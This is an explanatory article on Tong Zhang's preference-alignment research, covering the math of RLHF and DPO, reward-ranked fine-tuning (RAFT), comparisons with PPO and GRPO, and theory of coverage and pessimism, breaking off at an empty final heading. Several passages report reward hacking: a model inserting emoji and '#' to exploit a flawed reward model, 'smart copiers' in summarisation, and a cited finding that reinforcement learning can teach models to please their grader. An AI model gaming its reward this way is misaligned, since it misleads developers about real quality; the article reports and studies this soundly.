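# Tong Zhang's work on preference alignment: reward-ranked fine-tuning, RLHF theory and open training recipes

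## Who Tong Zhang is and what his alignment papers try to solve

Tong Zhang (张潼) is a machine learning theorist and a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Since 2023 he and his co-authors have published several papers on preference alignment, the stage of training in which a language model that already writes fluent text learns to give the responses people prefer. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people which of two responses is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce responses that the second model gives high scores. Zhang and his co-authors have proposed a simpler substitute for the reinforcement learning, analyzed RLHF mathematically, and published a full training recipe that groups outside the large companies can follow.

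### Career

Zhang studied mathematics and computer science at Cornell and took a PhD in computer science at Stanford. His homepage, *Tong Zhang*, lists research posts at IBM and Yahoo, a professorship at Rutgers University and research directorships at Baidu and Tencent. He was executive director of the AI Lab at Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind WeChat, from 23 February 2017 to 31 December 2018 (Geng, 2019, *Tencent AI Lab Director Leaves*). A company spokesperson told Shen (2019) that he was returning to academia. By March 2019 he was on the faculty of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), and Li (2019), in *Former Tencent AI Chief to Head New Sinovation-Backed Hong Kong Lab*, reported that he would also lead a laboratory the university was setting up with an investment firm. He then moved to Illinois, starting in December 2023 according to the department's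 announcement (Adams, 2023, *Computer Science welcomes 17 new faculty members*) or in 2024 according to his homepage.

Readers looking for his papers will find that Tong Zhang is a common name. dblp, a large computer science bibliography, lists him as *Tong Zhang 0001* and has 27 other numbered Tong Zhangs, including one at the Beckman Institute on the same Illinois campus.

Alongside the language-model papers, the dblp entry also lists results on optimisation and on bandits, the branch of learning theory about choosing among options when you see the payoff only of the option you chose. This background was relevant when he took up chatbots in 2023, because RLHF has nearly the same form: the model receives a prompt, produces one response, and gets a score for it.

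### One prompt and two responses

Zhang teaches RLHF with two toy examples in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, his slides for a summer school in Orléans in July 2026. The first illustrates supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which comes before any training on preferences. Somebody writes a prompt, "What is a black hole?", and a good answer, and the model learns to imitate answers like it. SFT requires a person who can write the good answer, and it gives the model no examples of bad ones.

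Comparisons fill that gap. Suppose the prompt is now "What is the capital of France?" Response 1 is "The capital is Paris." Response 2 is "It is known for the Eiffel Tower." Both are fluent and true, but only the first answers the question, so a labeller marks it as better. A preference dataset collects many of these judgements. HH-RLHF, the public dataset that Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used for the chat experiments in *RAFT*, has about 112,000 training pairs.

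A mark records which response won and nothing about the margin. To get a number, developers train a reward model r(x, a), which takes a prompt x and a response a and returns a score. The link between scores and marks is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how likely a labeller is to prefer response a₁ to response a₂:

P(a₁ ≻ a₂ | x) = σ(r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

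The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Suppose the Paris answer scores 1 and the Eiffel Tower answer scores 0. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, which predicts that about 73 labellers in 100 would pick Paris. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 3 predicts that 95 in 100 would pick the higher-scoring answer.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more likely, by reducing a loss computed on each pair. If a₁ is the preferred response, the loss is ln(1 + e^(r(x, a₂) − r(x, a₁))). This is 0.31 when a₁ scores 1 point higher than a₂, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower.

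The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to both responses' scores changes no prediction. It also uses a single scale for all labellers. If half of them prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the fitted gap between a short and a long answer is close to zero, which matches neither group's preference.

### The objective

With a reward model in hand, the language model itself can be trained. In this literature it goes by the name of policy, written π(a|x), the probability of response a to prompt x. The model as it stood before preference training is the reference policy, π₀. The objective that most of Zhang's papers study is

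J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − η · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) over responses drawn from π; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The weight η sets the price of moving. (Zhang's slides have β in its place.)

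The Paris example shows the trade-off. Suppose its two responses are the only ones possible, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy produces each half the time.

| Probability of the Paris answer | Average reward | KL | J with η = 1 | J with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the reference) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

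With η = 1, always saying Paris is worse than no training at all. With η = 0.1 it is the best of the three. (The exact maximiser has a closed form, which matters a great deal for the theory.)

In his slides, Zhang says that penalizing the trained model for moving away from an older and worse model preserves the variety of its responses and what it learned in pretraining. Dong and colleagues add that, because of the direction of the KL term, the trained policy can hardly produce a response that the reference policy would almost never produce, since the ratio inside the logarithm would be enormous.

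That matters because of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of giving better responses. A reward model is fitted to a finite set of comparisons and is least reliable on responses unlike any in that set. Optimising for high scores tends to exploit those errors. Zhang illustrates this by plotting, against the KL distance, how often the reward model predicts that people will prefer the trained policy's output to the reference's and how often they actually do. In reward hacking, the predicted rate stays high but the actual rate does not.

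The penalty does not help when the human judgements are flawed. For example, in the 2019 experiments that Zhang uses as the basic account of RLHF, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise text using 60,000 human comparisons. They got what they called "smart copiers", which mostly lifted whole sentences from the source. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. They preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article.

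### PPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, was the standard way to maximise J in the early systems. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the critic, estimates what score to expect. PPO then raises the probability of responses that score above the estimate and lowers the probability of those that score below it. It limits how much each update can change the policy, hence "proximal". The cycle then repeats with new responses.

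InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with SFT and PPO in 2022, showed why such training could be worth the trouble. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and did not claim to have aligned it to human values in general.

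Repeating this was hard for a university group in 2023. Dong and colleagues point out that PPO typically keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a single 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB. PPO also trains the policy and the critic, and training a model takes several times more memory than running it. The team ran its experiments on eight graphics cards with 48 GB each.

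The other complaint was that PPO is hard to tune. It learns by trial and error, and Dong and colleagues describe it as much less stable than supervised learning and sensitive to the scale and noise of the rewards. They were proposing a competitor, so they had a reason to stress PPO's faults, although the four models are simply a fact about the usual set-up. They also concede that supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, the less demanding alternative, typically gives worse results than PPO.

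Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. DPO needs no critic or separate reward model, and in the basic version the policy generates no text during training, so the process resembles ordinary supervised learning.

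Zhang thinks a separate reward model is still worth having. He argues in the slides that judging is easier than generating, so a good reward model is easier to train than a good policy. OpenAI, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. Zhang also cites an experiment from a 2024 paper he co-wrote, in which two copies of a model went through repeated rounds of DPO. A separate reward model scored the first copy's new responses, while the second copy's were scored with the reward implicit in its own DPO policy. Over two further rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an automated chat benchmark, rose from 10.09% to 13.86% for the first copy and to 11.13% for the second. The result supports his argument but doesn't settle it, because the gap is under three points and comes from one setting.

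### What Zhang has said about alignment and safety

The same slides give Zhang's fullest account of what he means by alignment. He starts by noting that pretraining teaches a model to continue text, while users want outputs that are "helpful, truthful, and safe". A model that has only been pretrained, he says, may make things up, ignore instructions or give inappropriate answers. He concludes from InstructGPT that alignment can matter more than scale. In the next lecture of the course, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, he describes RLHF as focused on alignment, and puts "helpfulness/safety" in brackets after the word. By safety he seems to mean a property of a chatbot's answers. An abstract for one of his talks, on the Siebel School's page *Tong Zhang*, similarly describes his group's aim as building agents that are more capable, interactive and reliable.

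An older interview, Asian Scientist Magazine's *An AI On The Prize* (2018), dates from his time at Tencent. Asked for the most difficult problems facing AI, he chose natural language and said that natural speech by AI was probably 15 years away. Five years later he was publishing on how to fine-tune chatbots. The rest of the interview covers Tencent's products, its Go program and his interest in using machine learning to study behaviour in virtual worlds.

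The interview, the RLHF slides and his homepage contain nothing about catastrophic risk from AI or about regulation, so his views on both are unknown.

The joint papers do make broader claims. *RAFT* opens by calling alignment with human ethics and preferences "an essential step" towards responsible and effective deployment, and its introduction mentions misuse, bias and toxicity as concerns. Zhang presumably agrees with that opening sentence, but the paper has ten authors and many papers in the field begin with similar statements, so it would be a mistake to treat it as his personal position.

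### Who led which paper

Zhang is usually listed last on these papers, the customary place for the senior researcher, and a student or junior colleague is usually listed first. Author order is a rough guide to who led the work, but it doesn't show who had which idea.

*RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning, the substitute for PPO) lists Hanze Dong and Wei Xiong as equal contributors, in alphabetical order. Xiong is first author of the theory paper *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, which appeared in December 2023, followed by Dong and Chenlu Ye. Dong is first author of *RLHF Workflow*, the open recipe of May 2024, and Xiong is second. Ye led the 2024 work on preferences that no single reward function can represent. Two later papers that refine the theory have Heyang Zhao as first author and Ye as second. According to the ScaleML Lab, Zhang's group at Illinois, Ye is a doctoral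 student there, while Dong has moved to Microsoft Research and Xiong to OpenAI.

Haoxiang Wang is first author of two 2024 papers on reward models that score several qualities separately, which can help when a single score hides too much. Han Zhao, an assistant professor at Illinois, co-authored both papers and *RLHF Workflow*. Nan Jiang, a reinforcement learning theorist, co-authored Xiong's theory paper, Ye's work on general preferences and *RLHF Workflow*. Zhao and Zhang have also returned to the problem of labellers who disagree. According to the Siebel School's faculty profile *Tong Zhang*, they and six students won an outstanding paper award at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, for a method of learning personalised preferences.

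## Reward-ranked fine-tuning, from chat models in 2023 to reasoning models

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) keeps the reward model and drops PPO. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model trains on it as in SFT. Zhang and his co-authors proposed this in 2023 for chatbots and image generators. By 2025 they were using it on mathematics, where an improved version came close to the best reinforcement learning methods. Much of the later work is about what a model fails to learn when it never trains on its wrong answers.

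### How RAFT works

Dong and colleagues repeat three steps until the average reward stops rising. First, the current model writes K responses to each prompt in a batch (2,048 prompts in the chat experiments). The reward model then scores the responses, and they keep only the highest-scoring one for each prompt. Finally, they fine-tune the current model on the selected responses and use the improved model in the next round.

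Here is the earlier question about the capital of France, with K = 4 and invented scores:

| Response | Reward | Reward plus 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The capital is Paris. | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Paris, I think. | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| It is known for the Eiffel Tower. | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| The capital is Lyon. | −1.5 | 8.5 |

RAFT trains the model on "The capital is Paris." and discards the other three responses. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change which response ranks first, so it doesn't affect RAFT. That suits a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose scores for a prompt have no fixed zero point. PPO uses the scores themselves, so if its critic predicts about 0 and every response scores about 10, PPO will at first make all four more likely, including the Lyon response. Dong and colleagues therefore subtracted 4.82 from their reward model's scores, which made PPO more stable and didn't affect RAFT. When they added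 random noise to the rewards, PPO learned much more slowly and ended with a lower true reward, while RAFT with K = 32 was more stable.

Ranking also throws information away. If all four responses are bad, RAFT still trains on the least bad one.

RAFT was one of several similar proposals. In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) trace the idea back to expert iteration, a reinforcement learning method from 2017. They also describe a close relative, STaR (2022), which trains a model on its own written reasoning. STaR generates one response per question instead of several, restarts from the original model in each round, and supplies the right answer as a hint when a question is too hard. ReST, from 2023, is also similar to RAFT, and Meta trained Llama 2 that year using rejection sampling, another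 name for keeping only the best responses. RRHF, also from 2023, takes its candidate responses from various sources, whereas RAFT mainly uses the model's own. The RAFT paper is most useful for its direct comparison with PPO.

A larger K gives the model better examples, with diminishing returns. Dong and colleagues support this with a standard bound. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, then

E[best reward of K] ≤ E[r] + B·√(ln K / 2)

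The last term grows very slowly with K, but it is useless as an estimate of the gain for the values used in the experiments, K = 8, 16 and 32. It is already 1.02B at K = 8, and no gain can exceed B when every reward lies between 0 and B. The real gain depends on how the rewards are spread. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 57% chance of at least one right answer in 8 tries, and a 97% chance in 32. In the chat experiments, moving from K = 8 to 16 to 32 raised the final reward from 2.180 to 2.251 to 2.329, so each doubling of K added 0.07 or 0.08.

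### The 2023 comparison with PPO

The main test used LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and the HH-RLHF preference data. Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, then trained separate copies with PPO and RAFT against the same reward model. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how poorly a model predicts held-out responses that people preferred, so lower is better.

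| Model | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 |

RAFT with K = 32 has the highest reward and lower perplexity than both PPO runs. The RAFT runs in the table had no KL penalty. When the team subtracted a KL penalty from each score before ranking, the reward fell slightly and perplexity hardly changed. But PPO's perplexity got worse when its penalty was weaker.

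RAFT's advantage in reward is less secure than it looks. PPO with the weaker penalty scored slightly higher than RAFT with K = 8. Both methods also trained against the reward model that produced the scores in the table, so a higher score shows better optimisation of that reward, not necessarily a better chatbot. The reward model matched the human choice on only about 75% of validation pairs.

Seven people compared responses to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred RAFT with K = 32 to the 0.1 PPO run by 66 to 14, with 20 ties. They also preferred it to the 0.05 run, by 44 to 32 with 24 ties, but that difference could easily be chance. GPT-4 was more decisive, favouring RAFT by 65 to 32 over the 0.1 run and by 69 to 28 over the 0.05 run. RAFT's responses were also longer, averaging 156 tokens against 128 for the 0.1 run, and length can influence judges as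 well as reward models.

The comparison is also uneven because RAFT updated all of the model's weights, while PPO ran out of memory and had to use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest frozen. PPO might have done better with full training. But RAFT avoids this memory problem because it generates, scores and trains in separate stages, so it needs only one model loaded at a time. Dong and colleagues could have run RAFT with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which was right on about 82% of validation pairs, but they used a 3-billion-parameter one so that PPO would fit in memory.

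RAFT with K = 32 took 7.05 hours, and the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours. That PPO run used a KL weight of 0.01, while the scores above come from a different configuration. The time saving was modest, but the gap was far larger for image generation. RAFT needed 8.4 minutes on one graphics card to adapt Stable Diffusion to a lower resolution, while DDPO, a reinforcement learning method for image models, needed 415 minutes for similar scores.

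RAFT's separate stages also let one model learn from another's responses. GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller open model, started at a reward of −1.23. It reached 0.210 when RAFT trained it on its own best responses, and 0.739 when RAFT trained it on the best responses from LLaMA-7B.

### Does inspecting the samples prevent reward hacking?

Dong and colleagues argue that RAFT helps with reward hacking because developers can check the selected responses before training on them. In one of their early runs, for example, the reward model gave undeservedly high scores to responses containing emoji and the symbol "#", and the language model soon began putting both in random places. The team noticed because the diversity statistics of the selected responses dropped quickly. They cleaned or deleted the affected samples, which was easy because RAFT generates its data before it trains.

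Most reward hacking is harder to spot than stray emoji. In another experiment, the team trained against two weaker reward models, built on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-1.3B, and used the 3-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality. With both RAFT and PPO, the larger model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the training score kept rising or levelled off. When trained against the GPT-2 reward model, RAFT reached a higher peak than PPO on the larger model's score and then dropped a long way. The team could detect the decline because it had a better reward model, but a developer who had one would normally be training with it already. The team recommends stopping early, since true reward typically starts to fall around the time the training score flattens.

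Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that reinforcement learning can teach models to please their grader, a motive that samples alone may not reveal. They did not test RAFT.

### GRPO and the minimalist comparison

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so RAFT needs no learned reward model. It keeps every correct response and discards the rest, a method researchers often call rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

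Its main rival is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO is like PPO without the critic. It draws K responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the K rewards) / (standard deviation of the K rewards)

GRPO makes a response more likely if its advantage A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If one of four responses is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right response then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. RAFT would train only on the right response. If the four responses are all wrong or all right, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives GRPO no training signal.

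In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues, including Zhang, tested how much GRPO gains from wrong answers. They trained two models on Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems, with four responses per prompt. The table gives average accuracy on Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench, over 16 responses per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct |
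|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not reported |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Plain RAFT roughly matches PPO on the Qwen model and is 4 points behind GRPO. RAFT++ nearly closes the gap with GRPO by adding two techniques from PPO, which are used when the model takes several training steps on one batch of responses. Importance sampling weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping limits the effect of that weight. Both seem necessary, because importance sampling without clipping did worse than plain RAFT. RAFT++ is hard to distinguish from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its success is weak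 evidence that ordinary fine-tuning is enough.

To find out which parts of GRPO matter, the team started with Reinforce, a much older and simpler algorithm, and added one change at a time on the LLaMA model. Their version of Reinforce raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones, with no critic and no comparison within the group. Dropping prompts whose answers were all wrong gave by far the largest improvement. Dropping prompts whose answers were all right had little effect, as did dividing by the standard deviation. Xiong and colleagues concluded that GRPO beats Reinforce mainly because it ignores the all-wrong prompts. They suggest that such prompts produce noisy, misleading updates, which is plausible because lowering the probability of four wrong answers doesn't show the model what a right one looks like.

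Reinforce-Rej is a version of Reinforce that removes prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect. It scores about the same as GRPO while staying closer to the starting model.

One result from the same experiment is hard to reconcile with the explanation. When the team subtracted the group's mean reward and changed nothing else, the reward did not improve. It should have, because this also gives every answer to an all-wrong prompt an advantage of zero. The comparison also uses only the training reward of one 3-billion-parameter model. Dropping all-wrong prompts clearly helped Reinforce there, but it may not be the whole reason GRPO works.

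### What a model loses by training only on correct answers

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, but then it slowed down and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the model's responses became less varied. A model that keeps training on its own successes increasingly repeats the same kind of solution and stops finding new ones. When the researchers raised the upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ did better late in training.

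*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for the same effect: RAFT's updates widen the gap between reasoning paths that are already likely and valid paths that are unlikely. One remedy it proposes is to discard correct solutions that the model already produces with high probability.

RAFT trains on responses with correct answers even when their reasoning is bad. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), selecting correct responses by the quality of their reasoning steps improved RAFT++ more than simply drawing more responses per prompt did.

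In the most careful outside test, GRPO beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 8 to 11 points. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting task, using the same prompts and answer checker for both methods. Chaudhry used 27 runs to search for good rejection-sampling settings but did no such search for GRPO. On the main comparison, GRPO reached 77.8% and rejection sampling 66.9%. The untrained model scored 67.3%, so one round of rejection sampling did not improve the model on this measure.

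In the main comparison, hard problems accounted for 76% of GRPO's gain over the untrained model. Rejection sampling collects few examples of these problems because the model rarely solves them. In the mixed-difficulty set, hard prompts made up a third of the prompts but produced only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses. Restricting the training to prompts with both right and wrong answers, as GRPO does implicitly, recovered none of GRPO's lead, although Chaudhry had predicted it would recover most of it.

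This test used a single round, but RAFT repeats its cycle of sampling and training. Three rounds, each sampling from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. GRPO drew fresh samples at all 300 of its steps, and RAFT++ also refreshes its samples throughout training. The result is therefore consistent with the near-tie between RAFT++ and GRPO, but it suggests that a few rounds of plain RAFT are a poor substitute for either. Chaudhry used one task and one base model, with three runs per method, and added the three-round test after seeing the main results.

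### Dividing the samples among prompts

RAFT draws the same number of responses for every prompt, which gives it plenty of correct answers to easy problems and few to hard ones. Yao and colleagues, again with Zhang as a co-author, worked out a better division. Let pᵢ be the model's success rate on prompt i, nᵢ the number of responses drawn for it, and Gᵢ the typical size of the update that a correct response produces. They weight the updates so that each prompt counts equally however rarely the model solves it. The random error in the combined update is then at most

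Σ Gᵢ² / (pᵢ nᵢ)

For a fixed total number of responses, this bound on the error is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to Gᵢ/√pᵢ. Suppose two prompts with equal G share 50 responses, and the model solves one prompt 64% of the time and the other 4% of the time. The rule gives 10 responses to the easy prompt and 40 to the hard one, which yields 6.4 and 1.6 correct answers on average. Compared with an even split, which would yield 16 and 1, the bound falls by about a quarter.

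Applied as written, the rule would allocate a large number of samples to prompts that the model can't solve at all, some of which have a wrong answer key. The team therefore added a correction that reduces the allocation when p is very small. With their settings, and G held equal, the number of samples rises as prompts get harder until the success rate is about 3%, and then falls towards zero.

Nobody knows p or G in advance, so the method, GVM-RAFT++, first estimates them from a few trial responses to each prompt. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it reached the same accuracy as RAFT++ in a quarter to half of the update steps, though that count excludes the computation for the trial responses. Final accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 36.4% to 39.6% on that model but showed no real change on the 7-billion-parameter version (49.06% to 49.13%). The same allocation added 2.3 points to GRPO on the small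 model and 0.8 on the larger one.

Five months later, an overlapping team that again included Zhang pointed out a flaw. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, eight responses will all be wrong 43% of the time. The estimated success rate is then zero, and the method drops a prompt the model could have learned from. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps sampling responses to a prompt until it has enough answers, up to a limit. Hard prompts get more samples because a model with success rate p needs 1/p tries on average to get its first right answer.

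The best variant keeps sampling until it has enough wrong answers as well as enough right ones. Mistakes become rare as a model improves, but the comparison within the group requires some. The method therefore spends computing time finding wrong answers, which the earliest work in this line of research discarded.

Reinforce-Ada beat GRPO with four responses per prompt on all four models tested, by 1.1 to 2.3 points. The extra sampling made each step 2.8 times as long on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times as long on the 7-billion one. On the smaller model, GRPO with 16 responses per prompt scored 47.3%, compared with 47.6% for Reinforce-Ada. GRPO can therefore get most of the benefit by sampling more, but Reinforce-Ada needs fewer samples to reach a similar score.

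Other groups working on the problem in 2026 reached different answers. In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) predict each prompt's success rate, p, from earlier results and from similar prompts, which avoids the trial stage. They calculate that the error in GRPO-style updates is proportional to p(1 − p). This is largest when the model succeeds half the time, so their method favours prompts of middling difficulty, whereas the formula from Yao and colleagues favours hard ones. The two differ because GRPO-style updates do not weight all prompts equally.

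They also differ on what to do when the first few answers are all wrong. The method in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) stops sampling early on prompts whose answers look likely to be all right or all wrong, and moves on to new ones. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) trains a separate policy to choose which prompt to sample next, and in its worked example the extra samples go to the prompts whose answers have so far all been the same. Stopping early saves computing time when the model can't solve a prompt, but many prompts it fails at first can be solved with more attempts. In the Reinforce-Ada experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of training problems on the first try and 81.3% within 256.

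## The theory of preference learning under a KL penalty, 2023 to 2026

The objective J, average reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution, and most of the theory that Zhang and his co-authors have published since December 2023 builds on this solution. They ask how many comparisons a developer needs, which responses labellers should compare, and when an existing dataset is enough. The first of these papers, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), treated RLHF as a bandit problem and included the penalty, which most earlier theory had left out.

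### The optimal policy and the DPO loss

For a single prompt x, both parts of J are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one:

J(π) = E[r(x, a) − η ln(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x))]

Now reweight the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

π*(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · e^(r(x, a)/η) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into J gives

J(π) = η ln Z(x) − η KL(π ‖ π*)

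The term η ln Z(x) is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* maximizes the objective, and any other policy π scores exactly η KL(π ‖ π*) lower.

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the Paris and Eiffel Tower answers half the time each, with rewards of 1 and 0. At η = 1 the weights are e and 1, so the best policy answers Paris with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73. At η = 0.1 the weights are about 22,026 and 1, and that probability rises to 0.99995.

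DPO uses the same formula in reverse. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, a) = η ln(π*(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) + η ln Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, where a₁ is the preferred response and a₂ the rejected one:

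−ln σ(η ln(π(a₁|x) / π₀(a₁|x)) − η ln(π(a₂|x) / π₀(a₂|x)))

At η = 1, a policy that answers Paris 73% of the time has an implied reward gap of ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1, which is the true gap.

### Coverage and pessimism

Even with unlimited labels, DPO may not find π*. Suppose the model can also answer "The capital is Lyon.", but no pair in the dataset contains that response. At η = 1, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the Paris answer is 2.72 times as likely as the Eiffel Tower answer, whether the Lyon answer gets 1% of the probability or 99%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that DPO is sure to reach π* only if the data cover every response that π* might give, which is hardly possible for a language model.

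A separate reward model also needs data that covers the responses it will score. Xiong and colleagues point out that PPO can move a model to a KL divergence of more than 25 from its starting point. At that distance, a typical response from the new model is roughly e^25, or 70 billion, times as likely under the new model as under the old one, so a dataset sampled from the old model would almost never contain it.

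If no new labels are available, the team's remedy is pessimism. They subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the fitted reward:

r_low(x, a) = r_fit(x, a) − β · Γ(x, a)

Γ is large for responses that the data cover poorly. If β is large enough, r_low is below the true reward everywhere with high probability, so there are no overestimates to exploit. Xiong and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most 2β times the average uncertainty of the comparison policy's responses. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy. One version of the method also does no worse than a chosen reference policy, however poor the data are.

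In DPO, pessimism becomes an extra margin inside σ, equal to Γ(x, a₁) − Γ(x, a₂). Γ is difficult to compute because there is no exact formula for a neural network's uncertainty. A common substitute is to train five reward models and subtract the variance of their scores. The team's experiments did not include a pessimistic method.

### Exploration with two policies

When labellers are available during training, Xiong and colleagues use two policies, each supplying one response to every comparison. The main agent is the best policy under the current reward estimate. The "enhancer" is the policy whose responses differ from the main agent's in the ways the data cover least, subject to a limit: η times the KL divergence between the two policies cannot exceed the uncertainty the enhancer explores. After each batch of comparisons, they refit the reward estimate and choose both policies again.

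The proof uses the fact that π* itself satisfies this limit with high probability. The enhancer is the most uncertain policy within the limit, so the uncertainty about π* cannot be larger. Each comparison reduces uncertainty in the direction it tests, and a reward with d features has only d independent directions. Once the enhancer's uncertainty is small, the main agent must be close to π*.

Theorem 3 in the paper puts a number on this. To get within ε of the best possible J, the algorithm needs about

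d² / (γ²ε²)

comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. It collects them in roughly d ln d rounds, and with high probability the main agent from at least one round is good enough. The theorem needs no existing dataset, but it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that each round finds the exact optimum for the current reward.

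The remaining symbol is γ = 1 / (2 + e^B + e^(−B)), the slope of the sigmoid at B, where B limits the size of the reward weights. When one response is far better than another, nearly every labeller picks it, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap. The factor 1/γ² is about 26 at B = 1 and 22,600 at B = 5. The formula shows how the number of comparisons needed grows, but even with B = 1, ten features and ε = 0.1 it gives about 260,000, so it is no guide to a practical labelling budget.

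If the existing dataset already covers π* well, the enhancer is unnecessary and the reference policy can supply the second response. The team calls this the hybrid method. Their guarantee for it also assumes that the existing dataset is about as large as the new one. They think this is realistic, since Meta started Llama 2's preference training with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and added 1.4 million of its own. But they say a fixed dataset can hardly be expected to provide enough coverage for the most advanced models.

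### Multi-step rejection sampling

Another way to improve on a fixed dataset is to generate better responses and label them with a reward model. RSO, a 2023 method from another group, is designed to draw these responses from π* and then run DPO on them. It uses rejection sampling in the statistical sense, whereas RAFT keeps the best of K responses. RSO draws a response from π₀ and accepts it with probability e^((r − R)/η), where R is the highest possible reward, so the accepted responses follow π* exactly.

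RSO accepts very few of the responses it samples. If a typical response scores 1 below the best and η = 0.1, the acceptance rate is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. With a limited number of samples, RSO therefore approximates its target distribution poorly.

Xiong and colleagues proposed reaching the target distribution in stages. They start with a weak pull towards high rewards, train a model on the accepted responses, and sample from that model in the next stage, where the pull is stronger. With 11 equal stages, the acceptance rate at each is e^(−10/11), or about 40%. The 11 rates still multiply to 1 in 22,000, but no response has to pass every stage, because each new model generates its own. The calculation assumes that every model matches its target exactly. In practice the team used three stages, with η at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

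### The 2023 experiment

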